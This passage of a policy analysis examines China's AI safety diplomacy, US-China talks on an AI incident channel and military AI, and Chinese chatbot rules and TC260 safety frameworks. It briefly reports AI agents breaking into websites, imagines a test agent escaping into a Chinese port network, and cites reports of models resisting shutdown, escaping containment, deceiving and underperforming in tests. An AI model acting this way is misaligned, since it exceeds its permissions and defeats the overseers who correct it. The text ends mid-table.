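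It also fits the second of the three interpretations, that China puts its effort into membership, training and standards. When Guo announced the ratification, he said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, but did not mention human control or loss of control. Still, WAICO's members could hardly have asked for much on frontier safety, since China is the only known signatory with laboratories near the frontier. If Beijing wanted to negotiate limits on the most capable models, it would have to do so with Washington.

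### The Shenzhen Outlook

China hosted the APEC summit in November 2026. The forum includes the United States, Japan and Australia, so it is a harder audience for Chinese proposals than the gathering in Shanghai. At the previous year's summit in Gyeongju, chaired by South Korea, Xi promoted WAICO and the leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030. The initiative covers innovation, capacity building and investment in infrastructure. China got capacity building, one of its favourite subjects, into a text that the United States accepted, but APEC did not take up WAICO.

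On 19 November the leaders adopted the 2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook, Xinhua reported. APEC works by consensus, and in 2018 its leaders failed to issue a declaration because the United States and China could not agree on trade, so adopting a common text in Shenzhen was a modest success for the host. Consensus also limits how far such a text can advance China's agenda. Only five APEC members (China, Russia, Indonesia, Vietnam and Brunei) are known to have signed the WAICO agreement. The leaders could have given WAICO a leading role in AI governance only if the United States had dropped its opposition to global rules.

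## Talks with the United States and the military uses of AI

American and Chinese officials have also held bilateral talks on AI. These talks test China's statements about AI safety harder than a UN resolution does, because the Americans can ask what China will do in return and they control access to the best chips, which Beijing wants.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Their officials held only one round while Biden was president, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and issued no joint statement. By their own accounts, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry.

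The one specific result came from the two presidents, who met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the pledge. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar promises, and American officials had been asking China and Russia to do the same.

The Lima pledge is narrower than the promise the United States made in its 2022 nuclear policy review, which was to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima wording covers only the decision itself. A leader who ordered a launch because a faulty AI system had reported incoming missiles would still control the decision, as the pledge requires. Xi also gave up little by making the pledge, since the Party was unlikely to hand command of its missiles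 to a computer program, and neither side can inspect the other's command system. Still, China accepted a limit on a specific use of AI, which it had not done in the Global AI Governance Initiative.

### One agreement, two accounts

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026, and their officials had met by the time Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the officials' meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue, overlooking the earlier talks in Geneva. Trump kept expectations for the state visit low. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted him as saying of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also." Xi used the visit to urge safeguards, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human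 control’* (2026).

By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed on a dialogue and on a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
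| Purpose | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and had renamed the technology "super intelligence". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House presented the new name as agreed between the two presidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a more careful statement from the Chinese foreign ministry, whose spokesperson said that China "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the question further. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "AI" throughout.

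In this case, the two governments use different words but probably mean the same thing. The American term, "SI incident", could still cause trouble. AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people in almost every field, so a lawyer who read the term literally might exclude an ordinary program that breaks into a server, which is the kind of incident the channel is most likely to be needed for. The White House clearly doesn't intend that reading, but the two sides would do better to agree on the meaning before an emergency.

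### Shenzhen, November 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the next round in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), he said both sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He added that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

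An exchange on testing would be new for China, which is absent from the summit texts on testing. It would also be awkward for both sides, because a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains some of the knowledge it tests for, and a government that shares results reveals what its own companies' models can do. Officials could more easily compare procedures, such as how long to test a model and who should have access to it. Neither side announced any result on testing after the summit.

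On 19 November, before he met Xi, Trump told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". Reporters heard his next remark differently. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "any form of robust regulation". If he said "globalist", he was objecting to international rules; if he said "robust", he was objecting to strict rules of any kind. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said the day before that the lack of global governance on AI posed an "enormous risk", which put him closer to Xi's stated position than to Trump's.

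Xi had described AI differently to different audiences that week. Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that, speaking to business leaders on 18 November, Xi praised China's large AI models for having "empowered hundreds of trades and industries". The next day, according to Global Times, he told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

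The two presidents talked for about an hour, by Ng's account, and also had to cover trade, Iran and Taiwan. Trump sounded more favourable to rules afterwards than he had before. He told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails on AI, at least on a minimal basis, a remark also reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Greek edition of HuffPost, which credits Reuters. On 20 November he announced that the two countries would have "joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no content or timetable, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) pointed out.

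Trump claimed an agreement on minimal guardrails, but he is the source for it. In the Chinese accounts, Xi proposes coordination, and none of them mentions a deal. Trump's statements before and after the meeting are easier to reconcile if he said "globalist" rather than "robust", since a president can refuse rules made by an international body and still accept a bargain with one rival. Such a bargain would be awkward for Beijing because it would bypass the UN and leave out the Global South, for which China claims to speak.

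The same day, Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin, and the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers issued a joint declaration. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the declaration's subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and the old principle that nobody should fight a nuclear war. AI is not on the list, although the declaration would have been an obvious place to extend the Lima pledge to Russia.

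More details could next emerge at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December he told reporters only that China would be represented in some way, the Greek news site MyPortal reported.

### A case for the incident channel

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself. The agent leaves its test environment and enters the control network of a Chinese port. Chinese engineers notice the intrusion and trace it to servers in the United States. They cannot tell whether it came from the American military, a criminal gang or a stray program.

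Milder versions of this have already happened. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if a similar intrusion hit American or Chinese infrastructure, it would be "unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other" that no deliberate attack was under way. It also quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks how the agreement defines an incident and who is at each end of the line.

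| | What the two governments need to settle for the port | What they have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | whether an intrusion counts if it does no damage, and whether a suspicion is enough | the words "AI incidents" and "SI incidents"; Bessent speaks of "serious" ones |
| Contact | which office answers at night, and whether it can reach the company and the armed forces | nothing |
| Evidence | whether to hand over activity logs, the agent's instructions and proof that it has stopped | nothing |
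| Deadline | how soon to call, and whether to wait until the cause is clear | nothing |

China and the United States would find it harder than most countries to agree on what counts as an incident. A Chinese official might consider it a serious *anquan* incident if an American chatbot spread fake videos of Party leaders, while an American official might see only a content dispute. If the channel accepts both kinds of complaint, staff in Washington could start treating its messages as routine protests. A narrow list of incidents would avoid this, for instance one limited to AI systems entering power, transport, financial or military networks without permission.

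Choosing a contact is difficult because the people who talk to foreigners may not know what has happened. China's foreign ministry doesn't run the country's ports or supervise its AI companies. U.S. officials might first hear about the agent from Beijing if the company had not noticed or had not yet told them. A useful channel therefore depends on domestic obligations, above all that companies report quickly to their own government.

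Evidence is probably the most contentious item. China's port operator would have to reveal weaknesses in its network, and the American company would have to reveal how its agent works. If blaming an AI were enough to calm the other side, an intelligence service could also do so to cover a real operation. The Americans would therefore need to show something that is difficult to fake, such as logs that match what the port recorded.

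A program can do its damage in minutes, so a phone call would usually come too late to prevent an intrusion. The call could still prevent retaliation, and for that a brief early message ("this may be ours, we are checking") is more useful than a complete explanation a week later.

All of this is within reach of ordinary diplomacy. Both countries belong to the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments negotiated within five months of the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a country to report a dangerous release "forthwith", give the time, place and nature of the accident, and keep a contact point available at all times. The convention covers all four items in the table, though the comparison is imperfect because radiation is easier to measure than an intruder's intent.

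A channel for AI incidents, however well drafted, works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have often withheld such contacts when relations are bad, which is when the channel would matter most.

### Why chips keep coming up

Chinese officials raised American chip controls in Geneva and have continued to do so in statements on AI governance. When Li Qiang presented the Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, he said that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would make AI "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, according to *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone* (Cairns, 2025). In the same speech, he called the shortage of chips and computing power a bottleneck, the Turkish broadcaster TRT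 reported.

The most obvious reason for this persistence is that the controls hurt China. If the United States wants China's cooperation on safety, Chinese negotiators have a strong incentive to ask for concessions in return. Trust is also an issue, since a Chinese official can reasonably ask why his government should disclose the abilities and weaknesses of its models to a country that is openly trying to hold those models back. The same argument persuades other countries, because American controls increasingly apply to them.

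On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in foreign data centres. According to Business Standard, the rule requires data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain American licences before supplying advanced chips to customers there, to keep China and other adversaries from using offshore computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Indonesia and Brazil are founding members of WAICO, so the rule may make two more governments receptive to Beijing's complaints about monopolies.

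The United States officially justifies its chip export controls on military grounds. When the Commerce Department introduced the main controls in October 2022, it said that China was using advanced chips to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. These concerns are serious, and Chinese complaints about "overstretching" national security seldom address them. A chip that trains a medical model can also train a model that picks out targets, and an exporter can't check how a chip is being used in a Chinese data centre.

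But American officials also cite a second reason, the need to stay ahead. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the United States was winning the AI race and "must stay ahead". He also said that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's recent admission that its own agents had broken into websites. The charge of overstretching is stronger against this second reason, because a lead over a competitor is partly a commercial interest.

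Trump's own position further weakens the security argument. On 20 November he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips", that he would be content to sell none, and that China would make its own if the Americans didn't sell. His commerce secretary favours sales and Bessent is more wary of them, according to KJZZ. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* identifies Nvidia's H200 as the best processor Chinese buyers can get under licence, and quotes Bessent as saying few have ordered it because China is building its own supply. Washington would not license the H200 if it considered every advanced chip a military danger. It may instead want to keep a wide lead over China while earning money from chip sales.

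The controls' effect on safety is also uncertain. They may delay the most dangerous models in China and give both countries more time. But if Chan is right that a shortage of computing power makes runaway AI seem remote to Chinese officials, the controls may also be why those officials feel able to put off dealing with it.

### Which autonomous weapons China would ban

China's main statement on limits to military AI is a position paper it submitted in December 2021 to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. In the paper, China asks countries to develop military AI prudently, keep weapons under human control, and not use AI to pursue "absolute military advantage", but the paper includes no way to check whether they do.

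Two other Chinese papers, which diplomats submitted to the same talks in 2018 and 2022, do propose an actual limit. The 2022 paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and supports banning the unacceptable ones. It lists five basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons, and the natural reading is that a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable.

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough force to kill. This leaves out systems that only jam, blind or disable.
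- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task. A single human confirmation along the way could be enough to escape the ban.
- **No possibility of termination:** once it has started, nobody can stop it. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets. The laws of war already forbid this, whether or not a weapon uses AI.
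- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected. A weapon whose software stays fixed after it leaves the factory does not qualify.

A commander might send a swarm of armed drones into a district to find and kill enemy fighters, with the drones choosing each target themselves. China's definition would not cover the swarm if its software were fixed, it distinguished soldiers from civilians at least some of the time, and the commander could recall it, because it would then lack three of the five characteristics. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a much wider ban that would make the swarm illegal. It would cover autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't predict.

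Critics conclude that China wants credit for supporting a ban that would not affect any weapon it plans to build. They seem right about the ban's effect. China wrote in the paper that the characteristics "include but are not limited to" these five, which leaves room for a wider list, but its diplomats have not proposed one. When they endorsed a ban in 2018, they specified that it should cover the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development.

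The American position is more permissive on paper but similar in practice. A Defense Department directive, last revised in January 2023, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It bans no category of weapon, though senior officials must review some systems before development and again before use. The drone swarm could pass that review too. American diplomats have long opposed a new treaty.

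### Summits and votes

Since 2023, governments have also met outside the UN at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The summit texts are not binding, so signing one commits a government to little, and refusing to sign is more informative.

| Text or vote | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | endorsed | endorsed |
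| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | abstained | in favour |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | did not endorse | endorsed |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | abstained | against |
| REAIM text, A Coruña, February 2026 | did not endorse | did not endorse |

China accepted the general text in The Hague but declined the more specific Seoul Blueprint, which had passages on risk assessment and on human control over nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi and Biden made a pledge in Lima on human control over nuclear weapons. The Seoul Blueprint also covered actions that "inform" a nuclear decision, as the United States did in 2022, but the Lima text does not. China may have preferred a bilateral setting, or it may have been unwilling to promise anything about its warning systems.

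China's UN votes are less ambiguous. It abstained on two resolutions, each supported by more than 150 countries, that expressed concern about autonomous weapons and continued UN discussion of them without banning anything. Since 2021, China has said publicly that weapons must stay under human control, and it presents the UN as the proper place to make rules. It could have supported both positions by voting for the resolutions, and it would have given up almost nothing. Chinese diplomats say the CCW is the right forum. Decisions there require consensus, so any member with a large army, including China, can block a treaty.

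The United States has changed its position on international work on autonomous weapons more than China has, supporting it in 2023 and joining Russia in opposing it in 2025. Comparisons between China and "the West" on this issue therefore depend on the year. China was more reluctant than the Biden administration, but since 2025 it has been somewhat less opposed than the United States.

Bessent announced on CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first wording would cover the choice of every target, while the second could leave everything below a large operation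 to machines.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question raised in the same article. The agreement is wider than the earlier Lima pledge, but the evidence for it is weaker because both governments published the Lima pledge and only an American minister has described the new agreement.

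Both armed forces also have reasons to limit human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its opponents. Liao also said that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must remain with people. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills from June, meant to preserve human responsibility in such systems, have not passed. If a commander's order to launch counts as human involvement in a major action, both countries could launch the drone swarm and still comply with everything Bessent described.

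## What Chinese rules require in the name of safety

Domestic rules are a better guide to official priorities than diplomacy, because the Chinese government can impose them without another country's consent and companies have to spend money to comply. The most detailed rules apply to chatbots offered to the public.

### How a chatbot reaches the public

Under rules on generative AI in force since August 2023, a company must file a chatbot with the CAC and submit a safety assessment before offering it to the Chinese public. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, describes how to carry out the assessment. It took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260 proposed the standard, and DeepSeek, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public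 Security helped draft it.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a full translation in May 2026. CSET mostly translates *anquan* as "safety", though the drafters' own English title uses "security".

A catalogue entry for the standard, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), classes it as "recommended", so companies can in principle meet the law in another way. They have little reason to try, because the drafters wrote the standard to support filing, and a company that fails to file cannot legally launch.

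Before collecting training data from a website or dataset, the company must sample that source, and if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect from it. After collecting, the company samples the data again, applies the same limit, and filters what remains. It may use data from outside mainland China, including Hong Kong and Taiwan, if it combines them "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. Using personal information generally requires the person's consent. The workers who label data must pass an assessment, and nobody may both label and review the same task.

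The company also writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it updates at least once a month. It writes two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one for questions the chatbot should refuse and one for questions it should answer.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
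| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable in each check |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

Only the 90% mark and the 5% limit on data sources are in the main text of the standard. The size of the question banks, the monthly updates and the other marks are in an appendix "for reference".

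The 90% mark applies to the model's unfiltered answers to questions about known risks, so it does not mean that regulators tolerate one bad answer in ten from a chatbot in use. For filtering, the company keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly.

The last row of the table requires a general chatbot to answer questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. One that refuses to discuss them fails, so the company has to train it to give answers that the authorities accept. A specialised chatbot, such as one for medicine, may skip subjects outside its field, but it then has to refuse questions about them.

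Since 1 September 2025, labelling rules from the CAC and three other agencies have also required providers to put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata.

After launch, the company must have staff to monitor the service and a channel for complaints. It must suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content. It must also let users stop it from training on their conversations, and if that option is in a menu, opting out must take no more than four clicks. After a major update, it must assess the model again.

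It is unclear how strictly officials enforce these rules. CSET's editor doubts that the more demanding measures are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, has also acknowledged gaps, saying in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), on China National Radio's website 央广网, that regular professional testing was urgently needed for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. The standard's instruction that companies check for backdoors had been in effect since the previous November.

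The standard also applies only to services for the public. A laboratory could use a far more capable model internally for months without meeting any of these requirements, although internal use is one of the situations where frontier safety researchers fear a loss of control.

### Sorting the 31 risks

The test questions have to cover 31 risks, which the standard divides into five groups. A European or American regulator would recognise most of them.

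| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Familiar to a Western regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | partly |
| Discrimination | 9 | ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | yes |
| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | yes |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | health, privacy, reputation, use of a person's likeness | yes |
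| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | yes |

Three of the eight risks in the first group are threats to the Chinese state and the Party's hold on it. The first is inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, the second is endangering national security and interests or harming the "national image", and the third is inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability. European countries also punish incitement to violence against the state, but EU law does not require chatbots to protect a country's image.

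Three others have Western counterparts, at least in name: terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, and violence and pornography. The last two, "false and harmful information" and any other content the law prohibits, are broad enough to cover both financial scams and political rumours.

The familiar names can be misleading. Colville found a set of sample questions that its sellers marketed as a supplement and that a body involved in drafting the standard had helped write. According to China Media Project, these questions treat academic research and public artworks as possible forms of "terrorism and extremism", and human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. So at least three of the risks on the list are political.

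The standard does, however, require slightly more questions on discrimination than on politics. It asks for at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups and 20 on each of the rest. This comes to 400 questions on core socialist values, 450 on discrimination and 280 on everything else, and the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

The rules cover ordinary harms to people, but their pass marks make political failures harder to hide. Suppose a bank has 2,000 questions, 20 of them about endangering someone's physical or mental health, and a chatbot gives a harmful answer to all 20. It loses about one percentage point and can still pass, because the pass mark is 90%. The refusal test may not catch the problem either, because it only has to cover the first two groups. But a chatbot that never refuses questions in the three risk categories meant to protect the state would almost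 certainly fail the refusal test. Those categories make up at least 60 of the 500 questions in a refusal bank of the minimum size, or 12%, and a chatbot may miss only 5%.

None of the 31 risks is about a dangerous capability. A question about building a bomb could fall under terrorism, but a company can meet the standard without finding out whether its model could help a skilled person make a pathogen, break into a power grid, or evade its operators.

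### TC260's framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0

Weapons and loss of control appear instead in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The committee divided risks into those inherent in the technology, such as poisoned data, and those arising from its use, such as fake faces and voices that fool identity checks. It asked for measures against using AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also warned, in one sentence under the heading of ethics, that AI might in future acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

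Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, kept the structure of the first but classified risks more finely and included principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260 also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in an article on the CAC's website that China Daily reported. He wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Safety researchers in London or San Francisco would share the last aim, but the first two include protecting Party rule.

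*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (November 2025) credits TC260 with recognising two ways AI could cause a catastrophe, through weapons of mass destruction and through loss of control. It also cites the committee's call for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks, though these would still have to be written and agreed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors to version 2.0, so some of the companies that would have to apply any guidelines already knew the reasoning behind them.

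TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhuanet's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The release came at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week in Jinan, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) noted. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has the committee's strongest language so far on runaway AI. It says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn and improve themselves, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. MIRI adds that version 3.0 lists disobedience and deception among the risks of models. The framework also covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, broke out of containment or deliberately did badly in tests.

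This is evidence against part of Chan's account, in which Chinese officials seem to share their companies' belief that rapidly self-improving AI is far off. The experts who wrote version 3.0 under the CAC's direction consider the trend already visible. But a warning in a preface commits officials to little, and the following chapter, on principles, opens by making AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), with risk prevention as the starting point and goal of the work.

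The larger practical change in version 3.0 concerns agents, which have their own nine-page appendix in the Chinese text. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview available on the Hangzhou news site 杭州网, Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so what an agent does online can now have physical effects. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, compares the appendix's provisions to personnel management. An agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its high-risk actions, and the operator cancels its credentials when retiring the agent.

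OhmyNews also compares the risks in version 3.0 with those the US Congress is debating. The Chinese list includes all the American catastrophe scenarios and adds threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare", damage to cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. The list also counts other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI, because they can cut off supplies. The commentary calls this the most notable clause, but TC260 had already listed export restrictions as a supply chain risk in version 1.0. Chinese negotiators who complain about chip controls in AI safety talks can therefore cite their own safety framework.

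None of the three versions is binding. Wen called version 3.0 a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and said that companies which follow it voluntarily may earn more trust from users. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a fuller system to 央广网, with self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators. Self-assessment and spot checks already exist for political content, but the system remains a recommendation for loss of control.

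Sheehan and Singer expected parts of the framework to become standards, and for agents this has begun. China has published GB/Z 185-2026, a document on agents' identities, but it is only technical guidance, which is weaker than even a recommended standard. The CAC and other departments also issued a policy on agents on 8 May 2026. It has no penalties of its own, but existing law may supply them. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, gives the example of a customer service agent that only needs to look up orders but also has permission to issue refunds, and issues one by mistake. The company could be liable for setting the agent's permissions too widely, and official guidance on permissions would help a court decide what a careful company should have done. There is no similar route to liability for weapons knowledge or self-replication, because a court would normally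 need a harm and a victim first.

The framework was written mainly for Chinese developers, but the foreign ministry has also used it to answer foreigners. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported that the day after the framework's release, spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited it when journalists asked about American AI researchers' warnings that the technology could kill everyone.

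### Emergency plans and laws

In February 2025 the Central Committee and the State Council revised the national emergency plan, which covers everything from floods to epidemics, and included AI safety among the risks that officials should monitor. This made AI part of the emergency management system, as the Third Plenum had suggested in 2024, but the plan doesn't require developers to do any testing.

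*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* defines an AI catastrophe partly by damage worth billions of dollars, and notes that this matches both the top tier of China's separate plan for natural disasters and the definition of "catastrophic risk" in a Californian law. The match shows that the two governments could agree on what counts as a very large disaster, but the Chinese plan was written for events such as earthquakes and floods, so the match is not evidence that Chinese officials have applied the tier to AI.

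The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, contains an article on AI in which the state promises to support research, training data and computing power, and to improve ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Regulators can now cite a statute when they supervise AI safety, but the article creates no specific duty for developers.

Rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. The draft that the CAC published for comment in December 2025 dealt largely with users' welfare. It required providers to remind people to take a break after two hours, obtain a guardian's consent before offering minors emotional companionship, and have a human take over if a user spoke of suicide. It also banned content that endangers national security.

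China has no general AI law. The State Council included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a government that has grown cautious after an early burst of rule-making. Academics still argue about AI law, apparently with little effect on policy. The CAC keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates rather than new binding rules.

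### Is it only censorship?

Chinese AI safety rules cover more than censorship. Some critics claim the rules are about nothing else, which is closer to the truth when it comes to enforcement.

| Concern | Main provisions | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | filing; the generative AI standard | binding, with pass marks |
| Children | the standard; rules on human-like services | binding |
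| Fraud and impersonation | labelling rules; the standard | binding |
| Agents that exceed their permissions | policy of May 2026; framework 3.0 | guidance |
| Help with weapons | the framework, from version 1.0 | guidance |
| Loss of control | the framework, from version 1.0 | guidance |

Child protection is the clearest counterexample. Under the standard, a chatbot suitable for minors must let guardians limit the time spent on it, must not sell minors services beyond their legal capacity, and must show content that is good for their health. If the chatbot is unsuitable for minors, the provider has to keep them out. These duties resemble Western proposals on children's use of chatbots, and they would make little sense as a disguise for political control. (The demand for beneficial content does leave officials room to decide what is beneficial.)

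The provisions on fraud can protect the public, but they can also help the authorities police political speech. A label on a synthetic voice can alert a pensioner to a scam, and a ban on using someone's likeness without permission protects ordinary people as well as leaders. But the same labels help the authorities trace political satire, and Chinese police have long used the offence of "false and harmful information" against critics.

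Chinese warnings about loss of control are real and have grown more specific every year, but so far they have placed almost no burden on companies. A risk ranking from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, helps explain why. It weighs the severity of a harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to AI Safety in China, it ranks data leaks by chatbots as a medium priority and loss of control as "medium-low", because the harm would be very severe but is unlikely soon. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring. A Western safety researcher would object to the method, because precautions against an irreversible accident are useful only if they are in place before the accident becomes likely.

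Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, ranks the dangers differently again. He listed six risks of AI in a 2026 article in the CAC's magazine, which HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarised. Political security comes first, followed by cyberattacks, for which he cited the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The others are leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies, strain on social governance, and changes in warfare. Loss of control is not on the list. Chen puts the threat from people who use AI against China well ahead of any threat from AI itself, though a security minister would naturally focus on enemies, and cyberattacks are also part of the frontier safety agenda.

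### Europe, California and China compared

Chinese and Western rules can be compared most clearly on dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. An official Code of Practice from July 2025 lists four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign it must show in another way that they comply with the Act. METR (2025), an American organisation that tests AI models, notes that signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework.

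California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and then keep to what they published. New York has passed a similar law.

| | EU | California | China |
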